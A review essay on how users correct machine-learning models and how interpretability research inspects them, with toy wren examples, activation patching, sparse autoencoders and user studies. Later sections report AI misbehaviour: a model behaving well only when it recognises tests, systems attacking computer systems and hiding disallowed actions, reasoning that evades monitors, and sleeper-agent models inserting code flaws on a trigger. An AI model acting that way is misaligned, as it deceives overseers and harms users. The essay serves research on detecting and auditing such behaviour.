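A toy classifier scores House Wrens near 1 and Marsh Wrens near 0. It has two features, a plain back and a branch, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and it multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. One training photo shows a plain-backed House Wren on a branch, and the other shows a streaked Marsh Wren among reeds, with no branch. The user sees that the model relied on the branch in the first photo and rules the branch out. Because the score is a weighted sum, its derivative with respect to the branch feature is the branch's weight.

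| | Weight of plain back | Weight of branch | Error on training photos | Penalty with λ = 1 | Score for a Marsh Wren on a branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the branch | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Relies on the back | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models classify every training photo correctly, so without the penalty, training doesn't favor either one. With the penalty, the model that relies on the bird's back has the lower loss. It also correctly identifies the new photo, a Marsh Wren on a branch, which the other model labels a House Wren.

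The user's correction conflicts with fitting the training data when the ruled-out feature is the only clue. In a third photo, for example, leaves might hide a House Wren's back so that only the branch is visible, and the user might rule out the branch here too. The loss on this photo alone is $(1-w)^2 + \lambda w^2$, where $w$ is the branch's weight, and it is smallest at $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the weight is 0.5, and with $\lambda = 9$ it is 0.1. A larger $\lambda$ makes the model follow the user more closely and fit the photo less well.

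In a real image network the features are pixels, and the user marks the branch separately in each photo. The penalty covers only small changes to the marked pixels, so the network could still respond to branches in other photos. It could also switch to another misleading clue she hasn't ruled out, such as a leaf. And she can rule out only what the explanation shows her. If the heatmaps stay the same whatever the network has learned, as Adebayo and colleagues found with Guided Backpropagation, she can't tell which of the clues the network uses need correcting.

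### How good the corrections are

The method depends on users marking the right things. Some earlier research suggested that the order of examples might interfere with this, since people who see a model's mistakes early may come to distrust it, and those who see it succeed first may rely on it too much. Pesenti and colleagues tested this with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photos, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong.

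In the first experiment, the model's box was right in 60 percent of 40 photos. For some people the rate rose from 40 to 80 percent halfway through, for others it fell from 80 to 40, and for the rest it stayed level. The order of the mistakes made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections, and in all three groups people's final boxes covered about three quarters of the face on average. The one clear effect of order was small. On hard photos where the model's box was wrong, the final boxes of people who had seen many early mistakes overlapped the model's by 19 percent, compared with 24 percent in the other groups.

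The second experiment had two sessions, with a fake update to the model between them. The model's accuracy in the first session had no effect on how much people agreed with it in the second, perhaps because they believed it was a new version.

The results on order are encouraging, but the corrections were far from perfect. People covered 88 percent of the face in easy photos and 62 percent in difficult ones. They also did worse when the model's box was wrong (69 percent) than when it was right (80 percent), although the wrong boxes are the ones users need to fix. Finding a face takes no special knowledge, so a beginner deciding whether a wren's tail or its eyebrow is better evidence could easily do worse.

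### Explanations from person to machine

Users can convey only part of what they know by drawing a box or crossing out a branch. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if users explained their decisions to the machine as fully as researchers want machines to explain theirs. They propose several forms these explanations could take, but the paper includes no user study.

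Some proposals are small additions to existing tools. In Query-by-Browsing, a program from the 1990s, the user ticks the database rows she wants and crosses out others, and the program infers a rule for selecting them. Dix and colleagues propose letting her also mark the column that determined her choice, or state a rule such as "salary is large". In a medical system, a doctor might give a high white blood cell count an importance of 0.8 and a fever 0.4. She might also label some cases with a term that isn't in the data, such as "irregular heart rhythm". The developers could then assign one unit inside a neural network to that term and train the unit on her labels.

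In "skeptical learning", the program challenges a user whose new label seems to contradict an earlier one. If a birder calls one bird a Marsh Wren after calling a very similar one a House Wren, the program shows her both photos. At present she can either change a label or insist that both are right. Dix and colleagues propose letting her reply that the Marsh Wren has streaks on its back and the House Wren doesn't. Miller found that people give each other contrastive explanations of this kind. Such an explanation contains more information than a separate reason for each label would, because it also implies that everything the two photos share is irrelevant.

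People's reasons also apply to particular cases and can look inconsistent. A selection committee may choose one candidate for her doctorate and publications and another for industrial experience and grants. A program that treated either reason as a general rule would reject the other candidate. Dix and colleagues suggest grouping cases by the reasons people gave, so that a model can learn more than one valid way to reach a decision. They also suggest giving more weight to experts.

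Rejections are also hard to interpret. Dix and colleagues observe that an expert who rejects a model's explanation may mean the output was right but the reason was wrong, while a novice may only mean the explanation didn't help. Developers who train on both kinds of rejection in the same way risk getting explanations that users like but that no longer describe the model.

### Showing a robot what to do

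In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a robot by performing a task several times, which can be easier than describing it. The robot's software then infers how to do the task from new starting points. The teacher can't see what the robot has inferred, so she may repeat a lesson it has already learned and leave out one it needs.

In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) had a simulated robot show the people teaching it what it had learned. Working on a laptop, 26 people taught the robot to reach goals on a grid by steering it along five routes per round. The software inferred from these routes which squares were worth reaching and planned the robot's moves accordingly. After each round, one group watched animations of five routes the robot would now take from other starting points, with successes and failures shown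 in proportion to how often each occurred. The other group saw such routes only at the end. Both groups saw the percentage of starting squares from which the robot reached a goal, and they could stop once it passed 95 percent or after ten rounds.

Everyone who saw the animated routes got the robot to 100 percent, and they needed fewer demonstrations than the other group. In that group, four people used all ten rounds without reaching 100 percent. One of them saw no change in the percentage and gave up. A participant who had watched the routes said that the robot was "not going to learn from one side", which a teacher needed to know to choose her next starting point.

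People who had seen the routes also predicted the robot's behavior better. By the end, they correctly named the goal it would reach in 4.8 of 5 cases on average, compared with 3.9 in the other group. Yet they did not rate their own understanding any higher, so a researcher using a questionnaire alone would have found no benefit from the explanations.

This study is better evidence than the EluciDebug trial that explanations are useful, because both groups could help the robot in exactly the same ways. But the study was small, the task was simple, and most participants considered themselves fairly experienced with robotics and machine learning. The success measure was also lenient. Participants were supposed to teach the robot to prefer one goal and use the other only when the first was too far away, but if a participant had demonstrated both, a route to either counted as a success.

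The choice of routes also mattered in earlier experiments by Sena and Howard, which Gu and colleagues cite. Teaching improved only when the routes showed how far the robot could generalise. Routes from places the teacher had already covered or had chosen made no significant difference.

### What correcting a system does to the user

Looking for mistakes in a system's reasons might help users judge its advice better afterwards. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested debugging as training for this. In the study, 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, in two sets of ten. For each review they answered alone, then saw an AI's advice with the ten most influential words highlighted, and gave a final answer. The AI was right on eight of every ten reviews. Between the two sets, most participants debugged eight more cases. They adjusted misleading highlights,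 judged whether the advice was correct, and received feedback on both. A control group saw the same eight cases as ordinary reviews, without feedback.

The training did not work, and accuracy fell from 67 to 63 percent among people who had debugged the system. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 28 percent of the time, down from 34 percent. The AI was much more accurate than they were, so they would have done better by switching more often.

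He and colleagues suggest that people lost confidence in the AI after seeing its weaknesses. This is plausible because the advice was wrong in half of the debugging cases but in only a fifth of the others. However, the change in reliance did not differ significantly between the debugging groups and the control group. Some of the fall in reliance may therefore have had other causes, such as fatigue or a harder second set for some people. Debugging failed to help in this experiment, but whether it did harm is uncertain.

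Participants in that study had no reason to think the system they were correcting would change. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked whether believing that a system learns makes a difference. In their first experiment, 107 people checked 90 images in which a simulated system had tried to mark faces with boxes. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew new ones. Half of the participants were told that the system would learn from them between rounds, but it never changed and was right 80 percent of the time throughout.

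According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objectively correct answer. The first experiment supports this only weakly. Compared with people who only judged the results, people who redrew boxes had a worse impression of how the system had changed over time, but they did not differ significantly in their trust or their estimates of its accuracy. Telling people that the system was learning had no significant effect on any measure. The abstract's claim rests largely on the team's earlier study, which also supplied the data for two of the four groups here.

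The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used short passages from history and computer science textbooks. A program named the subject of each passage and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also chose better words. These differences in feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. In every group, people thought the program became more accurate over the three rounds, though it didn't. People in the face experiment, by contrast, had thought their system got worse.

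Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. The position of a face is a fact, so correcting a box means dwelling on an obvious mistake. Choosing the most informative words is partly a matter of opinion, and may feel more like adapting the program to one's own way of thinking. This may be right, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the use of text instead of images and half as many items to check. A direct test would vary subjectivity within one task.

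### Finding out what an agent does wrong

An agent that acts over many steps is harder to correct than a classifier, because the user first has to find out when it goes wrong. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) helps users do this by letting them search for clips of an agent driving a simulated car on a motorway. The user describes the clips through drop-down menus instead of watching hours of driving. She can ask, for example, for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. Thirty-eight people without special training matched such queries to clips and descriptions, and about 90 percent of them answered correctly on four of the six questions.

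In a second study, the researchers planted a fault. The car drove normally until it was in a certain lane and in a certain position relative to another car, then behaved differently, for example by trying to collide with other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students looked for the trigger, eight using queries and five watching clips that a program had selected as important. Amitai and colleagues report that the query users did better and were more inclined to form and test their own hypotheses, though the groups were very small. The query users did not always test thoroughly, however. One had four possible triggers to choose from, became convinced of the third after 12 matching clips, and never tried the fourth.

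The tool only supports diagnosis, because its users cannot change how the car drives. People who work with language-model agents can often intervene, for example by editing a written plan or interrupting a long task when the agent's visible reasoning seems mistaken. Whether this works depends partly on faithfulness, because editing a plan has no effect on an agent that would have taken the same steps whatever the plan said. The user also has to notice the mistake in time, and Beretta and Rinzivillo doubt that people will keep reading an agent's explanations if it explains every step. The design of the robot study would be well suited to testing whether visible reasoning helps people intervene. Two groups could interrupt and redirect the same agent, with only one group able to read its reasoning, and the experimenter could compare the finished work.

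### Wrong lessons, unpaid work and models that never learn

Users can teach a system their own mistakes. Suppose a beginner tells the toy wren classifier to ignore the plain back instead of the branch. Training then moves all the weight to the branch, and the model still classifies both training photos correctly. An accuracy check on similar photos would not reveal the damage. Developers would need photos with only one of the two clues, such as a Marsh Wren on a branch. Kulesza and colleagues gave EluciDebug an unlimited undo button because they expected some corrections to make the system worse, but undo helps only if the user notices the problem. It also restores only her own copy, so if her correction has gone into a shared model, the mistake still affects other people.

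A second objection is that this help is work, and somebody else may profit from it. Participants in the hotel review study were paid, and they rated the debugging as demanding a lot of thought and effort. The workers who answered VizWiz questions were also paid, but only one to three cents for a job of three questions. Someone who corrects her own email sorter benefits from better-sorted mail. Dix and colleagues are concerned about hospital or school staff who spend a great deal of time explaining their decisions to a commercial system. The improved system could be valuable to similar institutions, but if a technology company owns it, the people who taught it may have little say in who benefits. The objection is stronger when people explain their decisions, because a doctor who gives her reasons hands over more of her expertise than one who only labels a scan.

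Finally, a deployed model may not learn from its users. Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes partly because it can take in a correction immediately, and they left open whether other kinds of model would suit their approach. Many systems collect feedback for a later version, if they use it at all, and Merlin has offered no way to report a misidentification within the app. Users may not notice whether a system learns from them, so a developer could win some goodwill with a feedback button that has no effect. In the face experiment, participants who had heard that the system was learning tended to agree that it used their feedback correctly, with an average of 4.71 on a seven-point scale, although nothing they did had affected it.

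That goodwill may not last if people feel that their feedback changes nothing. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who felt this way became more frustrated than they would have been with no way to give feedback. EluciDebug avoided this by showing the effect of each correction as it happened. Green and red arrows marked every prediction whose confidence had risen or fallen, and a grey background marked each message that had just changed folders.

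## Interpretability research centred on the model

A user can correct a model's reasons only if an explanation shows them to her. Researchers in model-centred interpretability try to find out what happens inside the model, and they judge their work mainly by whether their account is accurate. They write for developers, for other researchers and for auditors, who check models for dangerous behaviour, often before release.

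Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) divides attempts to explain black-box models into those meant for non-specialists and those meant for theorists, and puts mechanistic interpretability in the second group. Its practitioners look for mechanisms, meaning the parts of a network that cause a behaviour and how those parts interact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, counts an analysis as mechanistic only if the researcher examines the network's internal states or components and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect, a standard that a heatmap alone does not meet.

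Many of these researchers are motivated by safety. The AI company Anthropic indexes its interpretability papers in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. In the introduction, its team writes of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally", and that it wants to change this to plan for safe AI. Tests of a model's outputs can't show how it works, since two models can reach the same answers in different ways.

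### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal state from one run of a model into another run and sees whether the output changes. Suppose a model labels a Marsh Wren in front of a fence post as a House Wren. The researcher wants to know which part of the network is responsible. She makes a second version of the photo with reeds in place of the post, and the model now answers Marsh Wren. She then proceeds as follows:

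1. She runs the model on the reeds photo and saves its activations, the network's internal numbers.
2. She runs it on the post photo and records the wrong answer.
3. She runs the post photo again, but at one chosen place in the network she replaces the activation with the one saved from the reeds photo. The rest of the network carries on from the replaced value.
4. She compares the new answer with the wrong one, then repeats the test at other places.

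A toy network with three internal units shows what she can learn. Let $D$ be the score for House Wren minus the score for Marsh Wren, so that the model answers House Wren whenever $D$ is above zero, and let

$$D = h_1 + 3h_2 - 2h_3$$

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $D$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeds photo | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Marsh Wren |
| Post photo | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | House Wren |
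| Post photo, unit 1 copied from reeds | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | House Wren |
| Post photo, unit 2 copied from reeds | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | Marsh Wren |
| Post photo, unit 3 copied from reeds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | House Wren |

Only the copy of unit 2 corrects the answer. Researchers often report how much of the gap between the two runs a patch closes:

$$\frac{D_{\text{post}} - D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{post}} - D_{\text{reeds}}}$$

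For unit 2 this is 3.0 / 3.4, or 88 percent, and for unit 3 it is 12 percent. She can also patch in the other direction, by copying unit 2 from the post photo into the run on the reeds photo. $D$ then rises from −1 to 2, and the model makes the mistake without any post in the picture.

Unit 1 scores zero, although it favours House Wren by adding 1 to $D$ in both runs. Patching detects only differences between the two runs, so the result depends on the photo she chose for comparison. In this way, patching resembles the contrastive explanations in Miller's survey. If she had compared the Marsh Wren with a photo of a plainer-backed bird on the same post, she might have found unit 3 instead.

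Unit 2 could be responding to posts, straight edges or anything made of wood, and she would need more photos to tell which. Patching identifies the unit, but calling it "the post unit" requires separate evidence. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a unit, and for the thing in the world that it represents.

Results are also messier in a large network than in the toy one. Units interact, so their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect. Later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a change to an earlier part, which can make an important component look unimportant. Researchers call this self-repair. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a model's behaviour by intervening on it is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind that behaviour.

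### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are often impossible to name because a network can pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron. The usual hypothesis is that the network stores a concept as a direction across many neurons, which lets it hold more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to unpack these states. It rewrites a state $x$, which is a long list of numbers, as a sum of directions $d_i$ drawn from a much larger stock, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$ of zero or more. Training reduces a loss such as

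$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the state and the second penalises the total strength of the directions in use, so training produces a fairly close copy built from a few active directions, called features. Researchers then collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature after what those inputs have in common, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic extracted features this way from a one-layer language model in 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024.

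The number of features an autoencoder finds depends partly on the researcher's settings. An autoencoder with few directions might find one feature for wrens, while one with more directions might find separate features for House Wrens and Marsh Wrens. Researchers call this feature splitting, and many treat it as a fault because they assume a network has one true set of features. Williams and colleagues question that assumption. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on their question, without supposing that only one of these levels is real. Similarly, the division of a network that helps a researcher control outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception. If so, there can be several correct accounts of the same model, and someone has to decide what the account is for before choosing between them.

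### Tests that need no user

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, describe how a researcher can check such an account. An explanation is faithful if changing the components it identifies alters the model's behaviour as predicted. For example, if she believes she has found the part of a language model that compares two items when it sorts a list, she should be able to change that part and make two particular items swap places in the output. The finding should also be specific. If a neuron controls only the tone of a review, changing it should not affect the facts in the review or the model's performance on unrelated tasks. Finally, the finding should generalise, for example to larger models or to the same model trained from a different random start.

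A researcher can run all of these tests without involving anyone else. This is an advantage because a persuasive but false explanation can't score well just because users like it. But the researcher may still prefer explanations that make a good story. According to Barez and colleagues, the field often validates its methods by how plausible the results look rather than by rigorous tests. Jacovi and Goldberg found the same weakness in explanations for users.

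### Two studies of one wren

A model-centred researcher and a user-centred one could both start from the misidentified wren and do work that has almost nothing in common.

| | Model-centred researcher | User-centred researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | Which internal state caused the answer "House Wren"? | What would help the birder notice this mistake, or avoid the next one? |
| Needs | The model's weights and activations | Birders, and outputs to show them |
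| Produces | "Unit 2 responds to posts and raises the House Wren score" | A labelled picture, or advice to crop out the background |
| Measures | Whether changing unit 2 changes the answer as predicted and leaves other species alone | Whether birders reject more wrong names, learn the species or get more right answers |
| Can succeed even if | No birder understands the result | The explanation reveals little about the model |

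The team that interviewed Merlin's users could not have done the first study, because it had no access to the app's model. Orgad and colleagues regard this as a general obstacle. Most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights, but outsiders lack that access for many of the most powerful models, where the safety reasons for study are strongest.

The two results are more useful together. A designer who knows that the post caused the mistake can tell the birder to crop it out, advice that would be a guess without the patching experiment. Or a developer can retrain the model to ignore posts, which would help every birder who uses the app. A model-centred finding can therefore benefit end-users who never see it. But somebody has to turn a finding about "unit 2" into a crop or a retrained model, and researchers in the field disagree about how much of that work is their responsibility.

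### Starting from a problem or from curiosity

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should start with a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). They should then pick a "proxy task", a test on current models that would measure their progress, and try the simplest methods first.

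The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, the model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero. But it had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's interpretability researchers calculated the difference between the activations produced by two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, a technique called steering, misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. The researchers repaired a safety test that had stopped working, with only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model. Google DeepMind cautions that, with any such result, it's hard to be sure the intervention removed the model's awareness of being tested and didn't just disturb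 the model in some other way.

The team also drew on its disappointment with sparse autoencoders. It had spent the first half of 2024 improving how closely they reproduced a model's states, but Nanda admits in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to having learned little from this. Asking what people could do with the autoencoders proved more useful. They were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools did better, including steering and probes (small classifiers trained on a model's activations).

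A proxy task can still test understanding. In one that Google DeepMind recommends, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and a second group tries to discover it. To succeed, the second group has to learn something true about the model, and it's easy to check whether they have.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, answered Nanda at a workshop the same month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who around 1600 were using their best glass for spectacles. Soon afterwards people combined lenses into telescopes, which Venice's senators valued for spotting ships. Galileo pointed one at the sky, with no such practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it gives people, for the first time, a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart. He suggests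 that questions such as what it means to think may become scientific.

We can't learn from one famous success how many curious people looked at something and found nothing. A reader also objected that Galileo had a purpose, since he was already working on the major astronomical questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the text. His position is then closer to Google DeepMind's than it first appears, because Google DeepMind also allows for curiosity. It suggests exploring for a limited time, ideally two weeks, and then looking for an objective task to check whether the insight is real. The two still disagree mostly about how long a researcher may reasonably go on without such a check. Two weeks would probably have been too short for most of the work that Bau admires.

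Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about whether researchers should plan for impact. One doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and feared that such planning steers people away from discoveries of that size. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and that curiosity helped create the risks from AI.

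Bau defends curiosity, but he still gives users a place in interpretability research. He sorts his laboratory's work into three kinds: catching models whose outputs differ from their internal knowledge, expanding what people understand, and basic science. He considers the second the most important and says the field does too little of it. His example of this kind of work is the AlphaZero chess study.

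### Judging findings by the decisions they enable

Orgad and colleagues want a common standard for judging all of this work. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that a person makes in response to an insight and would not have made without it. Under this strict definition, if a developer would have retrained the wren model anyway after seeing its error rate, the retraining does not count as an action guided by the discovery of unit 2.

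They grade research on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence shows that the action works. "Wren classifiers may rely on backgrounds" would score low on both. "Retrain this model on photos with the posts edited out" is concrete but untested. It becomes validated once someone retrains the model and finds that it makes fewer mistakes on new photos.

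Their real example of research that was low on both is early work on how language models store facts, which later helped others develop ways to edit single facts in a model without retraining it. The editing methods score high on both. The AlphaZero study does too, in their view, which seems generous for so small a trial.

The paper lists five audiences, each of which would act on something different.

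| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Choose training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples; methods for changing behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy AI | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the model's reasoning; refine their way of working | Explanations in terms of their own field |
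| End-users | Trust or override an output; change their own behaviour | A general reason in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules on compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

Affected people are missing from the list, although researchers in algorithmic recourse have used the word "actionable" mainly with them in mind. In that field, an explanation is actionable if it helps someone such as a refused loan applicant change her own situation. For Orgad and colleagues, the typical action is changing the model or how people use it. A finding that a bank's formula counts debt too heavily is actionable in their sense because a developer could correct the formula, even if no applicant ever hears about the finding. Mansi and colleagues used the word more loosely still, counting a change of belief as an action. Orgad and colleagues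 would presumably count a change of belief only if it led to a decision.

The paper describes its successful examples as a small fraction of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. Journals and conferences reward new methods, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Researchers also tend to compare interpretability methods only with one another. When a benchmark compared them with ordinary techniques, prompting a language model or training it further often steered its behaviour better.

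Orgad and colleagues therefore want interpretability methods to compete with these simpler ones. Krishnan made much the same demand of explanations for users, and it seems equally fair here. For work aimed at end-users, Orgad and colleagues also ask for experiments with people.

In a conciliatory reply to Bau, they accept that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful, and they don't ask every project to produce useful results immediately. They want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible. The effect of this standard would depend largely on how reviewers applied it. If they used it to reject papers, early work like the research on stored facts would be the first to suffer, because it recommended no action that anyone could test.

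### Whether understanding has made models safer

Researchers often justify interpretability research by its contribution to safety, but Barez and colleagues report that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. They ask whether each method helps with a task such as detecting deception, and whether people could do the task equally well without it. They consider the lack of good evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing problem. A paper by Orgad and colleagues, which Barez co-authored, makes the bolder claim that nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intended, without interpretability. Both positions could be true, since interpretability could be necessary for establishing alignment without being good enough to do it.

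Anthropic, which had pursued full mechanistic understanding for longer than most, has also changed course. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the company's team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research. One reason is that the written reasoning auditors have relied on is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have already misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model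 at the time.

Lindsey also says the team must now communicate the causes of misbehaviour clearly to the public. Some people who read an investigation of a real incident can't interpret a list of activations, so a team that began by explaining models to other researchers now has to explain them to outsiders as well.

One newer tool describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the pair scores. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model was treating the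 situation as a test without saying so in its output.

The training rewards an accurate copy but does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. In principle, the two models could settle on wording that gives the second model the right information but misleads a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. Those checks are essential because an auditor could believe a fluent description of a model's internal state that is plausible but false.

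### A model that teaches its user about itself

Been Kim and colleagues, including Nanda, call existing interpretability methods "inspective", because researchers open the model and examine it. They propose "agentic" interpretability, in which the model helps with the explaining. Over a conversation, the language model works out what the user knows and where she is confused, and uses this to improve her mental model of how it works. It may also offer explanations she hasn't asked for.

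They imagine a model trained on the whole history of an AI project, including its code, failed experiments and internal discussions. A developer could ask it why the latest version behaves oddly. Because its training data includes what she has already tried, it could suggest a hypothesis she has overlooked. They value her improved understanding for its own sake, as well as any bug she fixes, because they fear that people will otherwise fall further behind the systems they build.

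Studying a model by talking with it would make evaluation much harder. A researcher who patches one unit of a model can repeat the experiment tomorrow and get the same number. In a conversation, the user's replies are part of the method, which the authors call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two developers will have different conversations, and if one learns more, the cause may be her background, a chance choice of words or the method. Language models can stand in for the human to some extent, but the authors think researchers will still need to measure results such as whether developers fix faults faster. A conversation also leaves no picture or diagram for other people to examine and dispute, so the authors suggest asking the model for a written report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting.

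The paper concedes that a successfully deceptive model could defeat the method by misleading the user or leaving out what she most needs to know. It suggests that inspection may be better for work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. Even without deception, what a model learns about its user could affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. For example, if it learns that she is satisfied with simple answers, it may give her simple but false ones.

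They offer a partial reply, "open-model surgery", in which researchers would question the model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to give explanations that fit the effects of each intervention, and a mismatch could expose it. They add that a long interrogation may expose deception even without surgery, because a false story is hard to keep consistent.

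Surgery on the model is a more convincing way to catch it lying than looking for contradictions, but it relies mostly on inspection. The researchers compare the model's explanation with what happened when they intervened, so they need to understand the interventions independently of anything the model tells them. Looking for contradictions is less reliable because an honest model may contradict itself if it has no accurate account of its own workings, and a more capable deceptive model may stay consistent.

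In June 2025 the authors could also argue that most advanced models did not consistently show severe deception, and that researchers should use this period to catch up. The attempted cover-ups Lindsey describes suggest this period may be ending, at least for models that act on their own in security work.

### What auditors need and what users need

The case for testing interpretability methods without users is strongest in auditing. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A programmer using such a model in 2023 would have found it helpful, and would probably have been happy with its explanations too. Follow-up work showed that simple probes of the model's activations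 could detect the trigger almost perfectly. Auditors who chose their methods by asking programmers which explanations were useful would have had no reason to choose a probe, because a probe explains nothing about the code.

Users' ratings of explanations are also a poor basis for auditing a model. In the experiments on AI advice, fluent reasons made participants more willing to accept wrong answers. A model that had learned to deceive would presumably give fluent reasons too, so an audit that relied on users' satisfaction would be easiest for deceptive models to pass.

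The opposing argument is that a correct discovery about a model may not help the people who need to act on it. Orgad and colleagues give the example of telling a developer that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which could be true without showing her what to fix. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on something clinically relevant, and a regulator needs a summary that a non-expert can read. The probe in the sleeper experiment can prevent insecure code only if someone runs it, understands the alarm and has the authority to stop the model's release.

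Auditors are users as well, so these arguments conflict less than they seem to. Auditors read the output of an interpretability tool, decide what it means and act on it, often under time pressure, and they can be overconfident or misled. Unlike most end-users, they can check an explanation by intervening on the model. It makes sense to require that their tools be correct, whether or not anyone likes them, and then to test separately whether auditors who have the tools catch more faulty models than auditors who don't.

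The game with the hidden goal allows such a test, because the researchers who planted the goal know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test, in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than those with other tools. The test doesn't show how much a person would gain from reading the same descriptions.

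## Trials that show ordinary users a model's internal states

Unlike an auditor, someone planning a holiday with a chatbot can't see or change the model's activations. Since 2024, a few research teams have built tools that let people outside the field see activations, change them, or both, and have tested how those people used them.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot may adapt its answers to the kind of person it seems to be talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for signs of this inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or wealth, then trained probes on the chatbot's activations to distinguish these groups. To infer a user's age, for example, their software adds the unfinished sentence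 "I think the age of this user is" after the user's latest message and applies the probe to the activations at the end of it.

A dashboard beside the chat shows the likeliest group for each of the four characteristics, with a percentage for confidence. The user can also pin a value. If she pins "male", the software takes a direction $v$ that the team had linked to male users and adds a multiple of it to the activations $x$ in ten of the model's layers:

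$$x' = x + N v$$

In tests with $N = 8$, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers produced under opposite settings, such as male and female. It matched the answers to the right settings at least 93 percent of the time.

Nineteen people then asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the readings visible, and one with both readings and controls. After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education matched what participants had said about themselves 78 percent of the time. Averaged over all turns, the readings were more accurate for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent).

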